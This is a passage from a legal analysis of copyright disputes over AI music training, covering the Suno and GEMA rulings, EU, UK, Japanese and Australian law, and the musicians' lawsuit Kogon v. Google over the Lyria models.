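In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta even though it had downloaded books from pirate libraries. The deciding issue was market harm. Meta's models could not reproduce more than about 50 words of any of the books, and the thirteen authors who sued had offered no meaningful evidence that the models hurt their sales. Chhabria thought generative AI could flood the market with competing works, including songs, and that better evidence of this dilution would often defeat fair use. Alsup had rejected the dilution argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. Both judges refused to count lost fees for training licenses as market harm.

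Chhabria's reasoning could help musicians more than it helped the authors in his court. Google offers Lyria 3 Pro to businesses that might otherwise pay for background music, so a musician who writes it could look for lost sales to those businesses. The agreements Suno and Udio have signed also show that a market for training licenses exists, though a judge would have to disagree with both Alsup and Chhabria to give that market weight.

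Neither ruling binds the court in Chicago. The appeals court above it, the Seventh Circuit, has criticized judges who concentrate on whether a use is transformative. In *Kienitz v. Sconnie Nation* (2014), the appeals court followed the four factors in the statute instead and wrote that market effect is usually the most important. Even if Google persuaded the judge that training is transformative, it would probably still need a good argument about competition.

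### Music cases in the United States

The record labels' lawsuit against Suno, filed in June 2024, could produce a more relevant precedent, but the court had not ruled on fair use by the end of October 2026. That suit covers about 560 recordings. The judge said additional works belonged in a parallel case, so on 18 September Universal and Sony labels filed a second complaint listing 60,202 more, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each willfully infringed work, or about $9 billion if the labels proved willful infringement of every recording and won the maximum.

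In its answer, Suno again admitted taking training audio from YouTube and this time named the downloading program, YT-DLP, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). It pleaded fair use and copyright misuse, a defense against owners who try to stretch a copyright beyond its legal limits. Ten days later, Suno asked to pause the new case until the court decides fair use in the old one, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

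Sony's July lawsuit against Udio arose similarly, after a New York judge refused to let Sony expand its first suit, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*. These procedural rulings affect how much money is at stake but do not address whether the training was lawful.

A federal judge in California dismissed music publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over lyrics from more than 20,000 songs, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. She allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, so the dismissal does not settle whether Anthropic could use the lyrics.

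At a separate hearing in the publishers' case against Anthropic, the judge called the company's fair use arguments "slippery". Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that she was frustrated at not getting clear answers about the categories of AI output at issue. A judge's remarks at a hearing do not reliably predict the ruling, but these suggest that a developer cannot easily defend its training without explaining what its model produces.

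### The European exception for text and data mining

The European Union's main exception for commercial AI training is Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis that extracts information such as patterns, trends and correlations. A developer may keep the copies as long as the analysis requires and does not have to pay.

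A rightsholder can opt out by expressly reserving the right to mine the work. For online works, the reservation should be machine-readable so that software can detect it. If the reservation is valid, a commercial developer needs permission to mine the work. A separate exception for scientific research does not allow rightsholders to opt out, but it covers only research organizations and cultural institutions.

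In the German case against Suno, the two sides disagreed about what counts as a valid opt-out. GEMA had reserved its rights in the legal notice on its own website. It argued that YouTube had also reserved them through instructions to web crawlers, a ban on scraping in its terms of service, and technical barriers to downloading. Suno answered that GEMA's notice was in the wrong place and that YouTube, which had only a non-exclusive license, could not reserve the songwriters' rights for them.

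YouTube's barriers are aimed at outsiders, so they would be poor evidence that a musician had refused to let Google itself train on a song. The musician would need another way to reserve the right, but YouTube's opt-in setting covers only training by other companies. GEMA's notice might reserve the right for its members' compositions, if a court accepted its form. All of this matters to Google only for copies it made in the EU.

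### The Munich judgment against Suno

GEMA's case concerned six compositions, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". Suno did not dispute that it had trained on all six. GEMA's staff and lawyers typed each song's original lyrics, its title and a general style, such as "Latino Pop", into versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's generator. They gave no instructions about melody or harmony. The judges listened to the originals and the generated tracks in court and found the originals clearly recognizable in the output.

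LG München I concluded from these tracks that the model had memorized the songs, meaning its parameters contained the works themselves as well as general patterns learned from them. The court held that storing such a model on servers in Germany was a form of reproduction, and compared it to storing an MP3 file, which discards some of the sound but still contains the song. Suno objected that its parameters had too little capacity to store even 1% of the training data. The court found this irrelevant because GEMA had to show only that the model contained these six songs.

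Suno also accused GEMA of provoking the results. GEMA had entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", though only four times for "Mambo No. 5", and it submitted one track per song. The judges replied that repeating a prompt does not steer a model, and that lyrics leave a composer free to choose almost any melody. The tracks are persuasive evidence that the model could reproduce the songs, but much weaker evidence of how often ordinary users would get such a result, because GEMA chose the clearest examples.

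The inference about memorization is also disputed. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some copyright experts believe that a model holds only scattered information, which it assembles into something resembling a song when a user enters a prompt. The judges considered it enough that a user could retrieve the song with an ordinary computer and a simple prompt.

The German court found four kinds of infringement: copying for training in the United States, memorization in the model, offering that model to the German public, and the generated tracks. The Law Society of Ireland's *German court's AI ruling 'remarkable'* explains that the court held Suno responsible for the tracks, rather than the user, because fairly simple prompts repeatedly produced identical or very similar music.

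The text-and-data-mining exception did not protect the model. The judges accepted that the exception applies to AI training and covers copies made to assemble a dataset. But they held that it does not cover songs that remain in the finished model, because those copies serve no further analysis. The judges also rejected Suno's argument that a developer meets its copyright obligations by publishing the training summary that the EU's AI Act requires. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, they reasoned that the summary exists to help rightsholders enforce their rights and does not replace a license.

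### How a German court ruled on American training

Suno made its training copies in the United States and argued that a German court had no power to judge them. The judges relied on a German statute that lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer in a single court, even if the infringements happened in different places. Lawmakers introduced the rule in the 1960s with traveling concert promoters in mind. The judges extended it to infringements abroad, noting that GEMA is based in Germany and mostly represented German songwriters in the case.

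The court applied American law to the copying done in the United States. It found that all four fair use factors favored the songwriters and distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). Suno's case differs from those two in two ways. Its generator produced recognizable versions of songs from its training data, which the plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had not shown for their books. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reported that Suno had also bypassed YouTube's download restrictions, so the court found that it lacked lawful access to the songs. Meta won in *Kadrey* despite using pirated copies, so the reproduced songs are probably the more important difference.

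Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* calls the judgment the first in Europe to find that training conducted entirely outside the EU can lead to liability. American judges may read its analysis of fair use but do not have to follow it. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* points out that only collecting societies can use the statute to bring such a case in a German court. The musicians suing Google in Chicago could not have used it on their own.

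GEMA could try the same route against Google, which offers Lyria in Germany. But it would first have to prove that Google trained on its members' songs, whereas Suno never disputed having done so. The lyrics filter in Lyria 3.5 that Constantin described could also make evidence of memorization harder to obtain, because GEMA's prompts consisted mainly of copyrighted lyrics. The filter might not block every such attempt, however. The Munich judges cited *Bob's Confetti*, a 2025 study by Roh, Novack and colleagues in which Suno's model produced music close to the originals when given nonsense words that sounded like the lyrics.

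The judgment was not yet final when CMS summarized it, and Suno is not publicly known to have appealed. GEMA can enforce the main orders provisionally if it first deposits security, which the court set at 150,000 euros for each order to stop an infringement. In November 2025 GEMA won a Munich case against OpenAI over memorized song lyrics, and OpenAI has appealed to the city's higher regional court, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*. If that court rejects the reasoning on memorization, part of the judgment against Suno would be in doubt.

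### The United Kingdom, Japan and Australia

In November 2025 the High Court in London took the opposite view of what a model contains. It ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image generator was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. The UK's copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so Google could not rely on it to train a commercial music model there.

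Japan is more permissive. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed people to use works, even commercially, for data analysis and other purposes that do not involve enjoying the creative expression. The statute gives rightsholders no general power to opt out, but the exception does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm their interests. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs has also advised that the exception does not cover training done partly to make a model reproduce the expression in particular works. Ordinary training of a music generator could therefore be lawful, but tuning one to reproduce a singer's songs might not be.

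Australia has no general fair use doctrine and no exception for text and data mining, and in October 2025 its government ruled out introducing such an exception. A developer that copied protected songs there to train a commercial model would normally need a license. The same training run could therefore be lawful in Japan but unlawful in Australia. Because Google does not disclose where it made its copies, its reliance on "applicable law" is hard to assess.

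### Why Google has not argued fair use in Chicago

Google's June 2026 motion to dismiss relied on the YouTube license and did not argue fair use. Complete Music Update contrasted this with the more common approach among technology companies sued over AI training, which is to argue fair use. Omitting that argument does not mean Google accepts that its training fell outside fair use.

Under the federal rules, a defendant normally raises fair use in its answer, which responds to the complaint point by point. A motion to dismiss postpones the answer until the judge has ruled. Defendants lose a few defenses, such as an objection that they have no connection to the state where the case was filed, if they leave them out of their first motion, but fair use is not one of them. If the case continues, Google could still plead fair use, as Suno did in October, without giving up its license defense.

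Google also has practical reasons to wait. The judge can assess the license by reading a contract, whereas fair use depends on evidence about what Google copied, how it got the recordings, what Lyria 3 produces and whether musicians have lost income. Google would have to prove the defense and would probably have to reveal much of what it has kept secret about its data. If it waits, it may also learn how the court decides the labels' first case against Suno.

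Courts sometimes decide fair use at the start of a case, but usually only when the facts are simple. In *Brownmark Films v. Comedy Partners* (2012), the Seventh Circuit upheld the early dismissal of a lawsuit over a *South Park* parody of a music video. The judges needed little more than the two videos to recognize the parody. A judge could not assess the training of Lyria 3 from similarly simple evidence.

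Google's chances would depend heavily on facts that are not public. If Lyria 3 rarely reproduces songs, Google could distinguish the Munich judgment and rely on *Bartz*. It would still have to deal with dilution, and its position there is probably worse than Anthropic's was, because Lyria 3 only makes music, while a chatbot has many uses, such as answering questions and writing code, besides producing text that might compete with a novel.

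### Companies that take recordings from YouTube

Google is in a better position than most developers on how it obtained its copies. YouTube creators are suing ByteDance, TikTok's owner, alleging that it scraped millions of their videos to train video-generation models. In October 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reported that the judge found it plausible that the creators had been harmed and that ByteDance had circumvented at least some of YouTube's technical protections. At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so ByteDance can still dispute them.

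Circumvention is a separate violation from copying, so a scraper could win on fair use and still have to defend a circumvention claim. US law prohibits bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, but not technology that only prevents copying. Suno used this distinction in Munich. It argued that YouTube's "rolling cipher", which hides the address of each audio and video file behind a frequently changing code, does not control access because anyone can watch the videos for free. The ByteDance ruling indicates that this kind of argument will not always end a case early.

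Google runs YouTube's servers, so it can copy the files on them without bypassing technical protections. That should help its fair use defense before judges who consider how a developer obtained its copies. But having a file lawfully is different from having the right to train on it, and Judge Alsup examined the two questions separately in *Bartz*.

If Google trained on a fan's unauthorized upload of an album, the musicians could also argue that Google had used a pirated copy, even though the copy was on its own servers. The upload license would not cover the music, so unless Google had an agreement with the owners, it would have to rely on an exception such as fair use.

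## The independent musicians' lawsuit

Ten musicians and one company sued Google in Chicago on 6 March 2026, in *Kogon et al. v. Google LLC*. They accuse Google of copying their songs to train its Lyria models and challenge its public statements about the training data. Law360's *Kogon et al v. Google, LLC* (2026) lists the case as a copyright class action before Judge Sunil Harjani of the Northern District of Illinois. On 8 June, Google asked him to dismiss all 16 claims.

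### The plaintiffs and the people they want to represent

The case is named after Sam Kogon, a New York singer and songwriter who has done session work with Al Jardine of the Beach Boys. David Woulard, the Chicago firefighter, sings in the R&B band Attack the Sound. The band's company is the eleventh plaintiff. Stan and James Burjek, a father and son, record folk rock at home in Shorewood, Illinois. The other plaintiffs are the producer Michael Mell, the four members of Directrix, and Magnus Fiennes, a Los Angeles composer who scored the BBC series *Death in Paradise* and wrote music for Coca-Cola and Ford commercials.

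Fiennes and Kogon both earn money when film and television producers pay to use their music. Lyria 3 Pro competes for the same kind of work, so these two could probably show lost income more easily than the plaintiffs who make music in their spare time.

In their *Complaint*, the musicians propose 15 classes and subclasses of independent artists, which they define to include estates and small labels. The copyright classes exclude any work Google used under a written agreement that "expressly authorized" training. A musician whose only contract with Google was YouTube's terms of service would still be included, because those terms do not mention AI training. The judge would have to certify a class before the plaintiffs could represent anyone else, so for now the case concerns only the eleven of them.

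The musicians want up to $150,000 for each registered work that Google infringed willfully. They also ask the court to order the destruction of datasets containing their music and, if necessary, the "deletion or remedial modification of model parameters". That could force Google to retrain Lyria.

### The alleged path from recording to model

The musicians describe training as a series of copies. They say Google first acquires a recording and stores it on its systems. It then converts the file to an internal format, cuts it into clips and turns each clip into tokens, the numerical codes that MusicLM also used. Finally, it keeps the results in a central store and reuses them for later models. The musicians count every stage as a separate infringement.

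The musicians say that the recording loses its copyright management information in the process. This information identifies a work and its owner, and includes the title, the artist's name and the ISRC, a code that stays with a recording wherever it is distributed.

Much of this account comes from Google's papers about earlier models. The token stage fits MusicLM and Lyria RealTime better than Lyria 3, which uses latent diffusion, so the musicians were partly guessing how Lyria 3 works. The mismatch does little to weaken their main accusation, because Google had to copy recordings to train either kind of model.

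The musicians pleaded many of the central facts "on information and belief". Courts generally accept this when the defendant holds the evidence, but plaintiffs must still allege enough facts to make their claim plausible.

| Allegation | Basis in the complaint |
|---|---|
| Google trained MuLan and MusicLM on very large music collections | Google's research papers |
| Google trained Lyria 3 on the plaintiffs' songs | Information and belief, based on the songs' presence on YouTube and the size of the earlier datasets |
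| Google took training music from Content ID | Information and belief |
| Google removed identifying information from the recordings | Information and belief, based on how training works |
| Google gave copies of the recordings to contractors | Information and belief, based on the model card's mention of outside testers |
| Google bypassed copy protection on other music services | Information and belief |
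| Google extracted voiceprints from the singers' recordings | Information and belief, based on Lyria 3's vocal controls and a privacy notice |
| Lyria 3 generates tracks that resemble the plaintiffs' songs | Information and belief, without an example |

The musicians support the Content ID allegation only by showing that Google had the files. They cite no document or witness suggesting that anyone moved those files into a training dataset. Google also had a reason not to train on the files, because many came from large music companies that could afford to sue. The copying claims do not depend on this allegation, since the musicians say their songs were also on YouTube itself. Content ID matters more to the claim that Google acted willfully, because the musicians argue that a company running such a system must have known that other people owned the recordings.

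The allegation about contractors is also weak. The musicians say that the "human red teaming" mentioned in the model card necessarily involved sharing audio from the training data, but red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave, and testers can do that with only the finished model.

### The copying claims

Four of the claims against Google are for direct copyright infringement. Two concern sound recordings, one concerns lyrics, and one concerns the rest of the composition, such as melody and harmony.

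Google's main answer is the YouTube license. The musicians anticipated it, writing that "a terms-of-service provision is not a training license". Google also told the court that the musicians' only basis for saying it trained on their songs was that the songs were on YouTube while it was developing Lyria.

That criticism is fair, but Google did not use it in its June brief as a separate ground for dismissing the copying claims. The license was Google's only argument against the copying claims of plaintiffs with registered copyrights. MLex reported that Google again disputed the allegation of training in its July reply. A judge may give little weight to an argument that a party first develops in a reply, because the other side normally cannot answer it in writing.

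Google has another argument against Mell and the members of Directrix. The owner of an American work normally can't sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has registered the work. In *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a pending application is not enough. The musicians wrote that Mell and Directrix had applied for registration or soon would, so Google is probably right about their copyright claims.

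Mell and Directrix can fix the defect by registering their songs and then suing again or asking to rejoin the case. But they could generally recover only their actual losses and Google's profits from the infringement. Statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work are usually available only if the owner registered before the infringement began. Independent musicians often release songs without registering them, so many members of the proposed classes could face the same limit.

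### Missing labels and locked files

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits intentionally removing copyright management information if the person removing it knows, or should know, that this will help someone infringe a copyright or hide an infringement. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. Courts generally do not require copyright registration for these claims, which makes them especially valuable to Mell and Directrix.

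Google replied that the musicians had not identified what information was in which file, or any harm from its removal. It also argued that the law covers only identical copies of a work, whereas the musicians describe tokens made from short clips. This second argument leaves out the musicians' allegation that Google copied whole recordings onto its systems before cutting them up. Those copies would have been identical.

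Google's argument about intent is stronger. Converting audio for training would remove the labels for ordinary technical reasons, whoever owned the music, and Google pointed out that the musicians describe an automated process applied to every file. The musicians also say that the MuLan researchers collected artist names and song titles to use as training text, which is some evidence against a plan to conceal who made the music.

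The musicians also object that ProducerAI displays the user's name beside a generated song and tells users that they own it. They call this false information when the song copies from theirs. Google answered that the musicians had not identified any such song, and that crediting the user does not falsify anyone else's credit.

The musicians also sued under the same law's ban on circumvention, alleging that Google or its suppliers broke the encryption on services such as Spotify, Apple Music and Tidal. Google replied that it did not need to, because the plaintiffs had put their music on YouTube.

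The musicians wrote that their works were available on YouTube, and they offer no facts suggesting that Google broke into any rival service. The claim also fits poorly with their main theory, that Google had an advantage because the music was already on its own servers.

### Infringement by users and *Cox v. Sony*

Two claims in the lawsuit would make Google responsible for what Lyria's users do. The musicians say that users generate and publish songs resembling theirs, and that Google contributes to this infringement, profits from it and could stop it.

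On 25 March 2026, the day Google launched Lyria 3 Pro, the Supreme Court made the first of these claims much harder to win. In *Cox v. Sony*, it ruled against music companies that had tried to hold the internet provider Cox responsible for subscribers who shared pirated songs. As Google quotes the decision, a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it.

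The musicians had sued 19 days earlier and relied on an older approach, under which a company could be liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it. They emphasized Google's admission that its filters might not be foolproof. After *Cox*, knowing that some users will get past a filter is not enough to make a company liable. The filter also helps Google's defense, because a company that wanted its users to infringe would have little reason to build one.

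Google has also relied on the ruling in a case brought by textbook publishers. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Cox’ Pivot Moots Publishers’ Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026) reported that Google dropped its safe harbor defense in that case after the Supreme Court tightened the rule. The safe harbor protects online services that meet certain conditions for handling infringement. Because Google dropped the defense, the publishers lost their bid to see evidence about how it had handled copyright complaints.

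*Cox* does not protect a company from liability for its own copying, so it does not affect the training claims. It also does not directly settle who makes a generated track. The musicians could argue that Google's software creates the song, making Google the direct infringer, much as the Munich court held Suno responsible for its tracks.

The musicians also claim that Google is vicariously liable, meaning that it profits from infringement it could stop. Google argued that controlling its own software is different from controlling what users do with a song, and that the musicians had not linked any of Google's income to infringement.

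All these theories about output have the same practical problem. The musicians did not identify any Lyria track that resembles one of their songs. GEMA, by contrast, gave the Munich court specific generated tracks to compare with the originals. Lyria 3 had been public for just over two weeks when the musicians sued, but they had access to it and could have tried to generate tracks for a similar comparison.

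### False endorsement

The Lanham Act, the main US law on trademarks and false advertising, lets people sue if a company's use of their identity could make customers think they endorse its product. The musicians say Lyria 3 makes this confusion likely by accepting artists' names in prompts and producing realistic voices. They add that Dream Track, which used the voices of artists who had agreed to take part, led the public to expect that musicians had approved Google's AI songs.

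Google answered that few people would recognize the plaintiffs, whom it called "lesser-known musicians," so nobody could be confused about an endorsement by them. It also said that they had given no example of a track that misled anyone. The plaintiffs' endorsement claim would be much stronger if a famous singer made it.

### The false advertising claim

The musicians also challenged Google's statements about its training data under the Lanham Act, which lets a business sue a competitor for false or misleading advertising. The business has to show that the advertising deceived, or tended to deceive, a substantial part of its audience, that the falsehood mattered to buyers, and that the business lost money or reputation as a result.

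The musicians object to three statements Google made in February: that it had a right to use the training music, that it designed Lyria 3 for original expression, and that its filters check tracks against existing content. On the first, they quote the "very mindful" phrase from the blog post and the fuller wording, with its three grounds, that a Google spokesperson gave the *Los Angeles Times* on the day Lyria 3 came out. They sued before Google launched Lyria 3 Pro, so they do not cite the March announcement. Google used almost the same words there, however, so their claim challenges the substance of the rights statement.

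The musicians wrote that Google said it trains "only" on such music, but they put "only" outside their quotation marks, so it is their paraphrase. Google repeated it in its brief without correcting it. In the same passage, Google listed a statement that its filters "meaningfully" vet tracks for rights conflicts, which is also the musicians' description, not Google's. Neither document is good evidence that Google made these stronger promises.

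The musicians argue that the sourcing statement was false because no terms of service or partner agreement authorized Google to copy their works for training. But the statement also cited applicable law, so to prove that Google had no right to use their songs, the musicians would also need to defeat a fair use defense.

The statement may also be hard to challenge because it expresses a legal conclusion. Courts often treat a company's position on an unsettled legal question as an opinion, which cannot easily be false in the way a claim about a product's ingredients can. Google did not make this argument in its brief, or defend the statement as true in the section on false advertising. It argued instead that the statement had not caused the musicians any loss.

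The musicians would need to prove that Google's statement caused them to lose work. Suppose an advertising agency that usually hires Fiennes reads that Google had the right to use its training music, concludes that a Lyria track is legally safe, and makes one instead of hiring him. Google's statement caused his loss if the agency would otherwise have hired him, but not if it would have chosen Lyria anyway because a track costs almost nothing and takes seconds to make. The musicians do not name any buyer who relied on the statement.

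Google's argument is strong for that reason. Google also argued that the claim alleges a kind of fraud, which a plaintiff must plead in more detail than usual, and that the musicians had not described anyone the statements deceived.

The musicians could strengthen the claim by adding Google's later statements. In April, Google repeated its wording under a heading about commercial safety to business customers, who are more likely than *Los Angeles Times* readers to be choosing between Lyria and a composer. A product announcement is also easier to call advertising than a spokesperson's answer to a reporter. But the musicians would still need evidence that the wording changed a buyer's decision.

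If the musicians won, the court could order Google to publish corrections, which might reveal more about the training data than damages would. The musicians also accuse Google of misleading people by not disclosing whose music it used. False advertising is hard to prove from silence alone, so this claim would probably succeed only if the silence made one of Google's statements misleading.

The musicians brought similar claims under two Illinois consumer laws. Google argued that these fail for the same reasons and that federal copyright law overrides them. For the second argument, it wrote that whether its source material was "authorized" is central to the copyright claims. Google thus accepts that a court would have to resolve the copyright dispute to know whether its sourcing claims are true.

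### Voiceprints

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to obtain a written release before collecting a person's voiceprint. Woulard, the Burjeks and the members of Directrix, who all live in Illinois, say Google collected their voiceprints from their recordings. The law provides for damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one.

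The musicians count each recorded performance as a separate violation, citing a 2023 Illinois Supreme Court decision. Lawmakers amended the act the following year so that a person can generally recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier in the same way.

The musicians argue that Google could not have built Lyria 3's voice controls without measuring individual voices. These controls let users choose a male or female singer and ask for a voice that is, for example, gravelly or soulful. The musicians also cite as evidence ProducerAI's privacy notice, in which Google wrote that its models may extract a "biometric voiceprint" from a vocal recording.

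Google replied that the notice covers recordings that ProducerAI's users upload, not the music used for training. It also argued that a voiceprint, like a fingerprint, must be able to identify a particular person. A model could learn what "gravelly" means from thousands of singers without keeping a profile of any of them, so the vocal controls are weak evidence of voiceprints.

Judge Harjani has rejected similar reasoning before. In *Martell v. X Corp.* (2024), a man argued that software must have scanned his face because it converted uploaded photos into digital codes. The judge dismissed the claim because a code for a whole photo does not imply a scan of the face in it. The musicians similarly infer voiceprints from finished vocals.

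Some of Google's other arguments are weaker. It said that anyone can inspect Magenta RealTime, which it described as sharing Lyria's architecture, and that the musicians had not found a voiceprint in it. But Magenta RealTime shares its architecture with Lyria RealTime, not Lyria 3, and Google trained it on mostly instrumental music. Google also said the musicians undermined their own claim by alleging that it had stripped artists' names from the recordings. A voice can be recognizable without a name, though the missing names would make it harder for Google to match a voice to a person.

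Google has conceded that the upload license does not cover the voiceprint claim, so it argues instead for preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state claims equivalent to copyright. Google argued that the musicians had licensed their recordings and were using the privacy law to take back that permission. It relied partly on a 1986 ruling that baseball players could not use their publicity rights to control broadcasts of their games.

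The musicians answered this in advance, writing that a privacy claim requires proof that Google collected biometric data without written consent, which no copyright claim requires. Their argument is stronger on this point. A measurement that identifies a singer is not a copy of her song, and the baseball case was about images of players in a broadcast, not biometric data. Google is more likely to defeat the claim by showing that the musicians have not plausibly alleged a voiceprint.

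The same Illinois plaintiffs also sued under the state's Right of Publicity Act, which protects people from unauthorized commercial use of their identity. A 2024 amendment covers AI-generated replicas of a person's voice. Google answered that the musicians had identified no such replica and that it had not used their voices to advertise anything. It also argued that the amendment covers distribution to the public, while Lyria sends each track only to the user who requested it. This last argument is less convincing for ProducerAI, because the musicians say its generated songs appear on public pages.

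### Where the case stands

Judge Harjani scheduled a first hearing by telephone for 26 May and asked the parties for a joint report due a week before it, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Sunil R. Harjani assigned Kogon v. Google* (2026). Google filed its motion to dismiss on 8 June and its reply in July. Since a reply normally responds to an opposition, the musicians had presumably filed one by then, but its contents are not publicly known. As of early December, the press had not reported a ruling, an amended complaint or any exchange of evidence, though the court's docket may contain filings that no outlet has covered.

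Google wants the case dismissed "with prejudice", which would prevent the musicians from bringing the same claims again. Judges often let plaintiffs fix a first complaint, as Law360 reported the judge did for the music publishers suing Anthropic over lyrics. If allowed to do so, the musicians could add the March announcement, new copyright registrations and examples of Lyria's output.

Examples of Lyria's output could matter a great deal. In July 2026, the legal blog Inside Class Actions reports, a court ruled in *Thele v. Google*, a California case about Google's decision to turn on Gemini by default in Gmail and other services. The court held that describing what an AI tool could do did not establish a concrete injury without facts showing that it had accessed or used the plaintiffs' data. The ruling does not bind Judge Harjani, but the musicians' claims about Lyria's output have a similar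 gap. Their copying claims are less vulnerable because they allege that Google actually copied their songs, even if they have to infer it.

The judge's ruling on the motion will not determine whether those songs are in the training data, because at this stage he takes plausible allegations as true. If he dismisses the copying claims because of the license, he will have decided that YouTube's terms permit the alleged training, and Google may never have to say whether it happened. If he lets the claims continue, he will have found only that they warrant further examination.

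The musicians would then be able to demand evidence from Google. They say its dataset lists and processing logs would show whether a particular song was used. If the audio still exists, Google could also search it with the kind of fingerprinting it uses for Content ID. But courts often let companies keep commercially sensitive evidence confidential, so the musicians' lawyers could learn what Google used to train Lyria 3 long before the public does.

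## How artists and industry groups responded

Outside court, few musicians or industry groups have publicly challenged or defended Google's claim that it had a right to use Lyria 3's training data. Most of the criticism came from trade journalists and bloggers. Musicians who worked with Google praised its tools but did not mention the data in the comments that Google and the press quoted.

### Comments on Lyria 3 and the rights statement

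Criticism began on 18 February, the day Google launched Lyria 3. A commenter on X, whom MusicRadar did not name, wrote that Google's explanation "sounds worryingly like intentional misdirection". The commenter advised people to assume that Google had trained on copyrighted work without a license unless the company said otherwise.

The commenter was reacting to Google's phrase about being "mindful of copyright". MusicRadar quoted the post after the fuller wording that Google gave Billboard, so the post reads like a reply to the three grounds. The fuller wording is less evasive because it at least includes what Google relied on, but it doesn't resolve the commenter's concern, since "applicable law" could cover unlicensed recordings. The word "intentional" is a guess about Google's motives.

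When the musicians sued in March, Complete Music Update asked what would happen to independent artists even if Google had obtained permission from the bigger labels. It also noted that Google could benefit from losing the legal argument, because if every AI company needed licenses, Google's existing contracts with the music industry would give it an advantage over start-ups.

Three American trade bodies have made no known public statement about Lyria 3 or Google's rights statement: the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the National Music Publishers' Association, and the American Association of Independent Music (A2IM), which represents independent labels. They may have commented without press coverage. Music Business Worldwide quoted no label or trade body on the training data in its reports on the launches of Lyria 3 and Lyria 3.5.

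Music Business Worldwide ended its February report with a remark by Lucian Grainge, Universal's chief executive, about the company's October 2025 agreement with YouTube. He said the agreement included "really important guardrails and protection for our artists and writers" concerning AI-generated content. Grainge spoke months before Lyria 3 came out, so he was not endorsing the model. The agreement's terms are not public, and the guardrails might restrict training, imitation of artists or both.

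### Musicians who worked with Google

In its Lyria 3 Pro announcement, Google named two musicians who had used Lyria, including François K, a DJ and producer who was making a song with it. Music In Africa's *Google unveils Lyria 3 Pro with extended AI music generation capabilities* quotes him as saying that "the progress on Lyria 3 is incredible, especially the fidelity and musicality". He said he never uses generative AI by simply pressing a button, and that it helps him refine his ideas. He had worked with Google on the development process, and he did not mention training data.

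Music In Africa also reported that Google had trained the system partly on "licensed datasets". That is the publication's paraphrase, and Google did not say this in its announcement.

The other musician was Yung Spielburg, a Grammy-winning producer who used Lyria in his score for the short film *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*. Google did not quote him in the announcement. Google DeepMind wrote that the sounds he created were "technically impossible to manifest by any other means", but it was praising its own product. The film was also a Google project. According to Sundance Institute's *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, Spielburg publicly discussed its AI-assisted methods with the director, the supervising animator and the visual effects supervisor, who all worked at Google DeepMind.

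Google has publicized other well-known users without quoting them. Roman (2026) wrote in *ProducerAI* that Wyclef Jean had used Lyria while developing a song, and that the rapper Lecrae and The Chainsmokers were part of ProducerAI's community. The Chainsmokers had also advised the start-up that created ProducerAI.

Users of the Music AI Sandbox, Google's experimental tools for professionals, have said more, although about versions before Lyria 3. Sethumadhavan (2024), in *How songwriter Justin Tranter helped evolve Music AI Sandbox*, described a six-week collaboration in which Google's staff spent 36 hours with Tranter, a Grammy-nominated songwriter. "As a songwriter, of course I was apprehensive at first," Tranter said, explaining that they were protective of their community, but they came to believe that the tools empower songwriters. In the published remarks, Tranter did not say whether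 the apprehension was about training, lost work or something else.

Four more users commented in Google DeepMind's *Music AI Sandbox, now with new features and broader access* (2025), which also introduced Lyria 2. Isabella Kensington praised a feature that continues a piece from a short clip because it suggested ways to produce her songs. Sidecar Tommy uploaded a melody and turned it into orchestrations. Adrie expressed "mixed feelings about AI" and predicted that music would always need a human touch.

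The fourth, The Range, called the Sandbox "an infinite sample library" and said it helped with writer's block. Musicians who buy an ordinary sample library normally get permission to use its recordings. None of the four artists discussed whether Google had similar permission for the recordings used to train the Sandbox.

These comments are good evidence that some professionals find the tools useful, particularly as Adrie's included reservations. But Google selected and published them, so they can't show what musicians in general think. They also don't show that the users approved of how Google got its training data, since a songwriter could enjoy using the Sandbox and still want Google to ask before training on her songs. Google DeepMind says it works with artists to "shape guardrails that address their concerns", but it does not list the concerns.

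Kensington and Adrie were TuneCore and Believe artists, and their comments appeared a year before Believe agreed to offer Flow Music. Denis Ladegaillerie, Believe's chief executive, also praised generative AI shortly before that partnership, telling Music Business Worldwide that it would "democratize creativity" and lead to powerful new forms of music. He was speaking about the technology in general, and he said at the same time that Believe was blocking tracks from unlicensed generators. His enthusiasm therefore seems to depend on licensing, but in the quoted remarks he does not explain how Google met that standard.

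### Reactions to Google's argument about uploads

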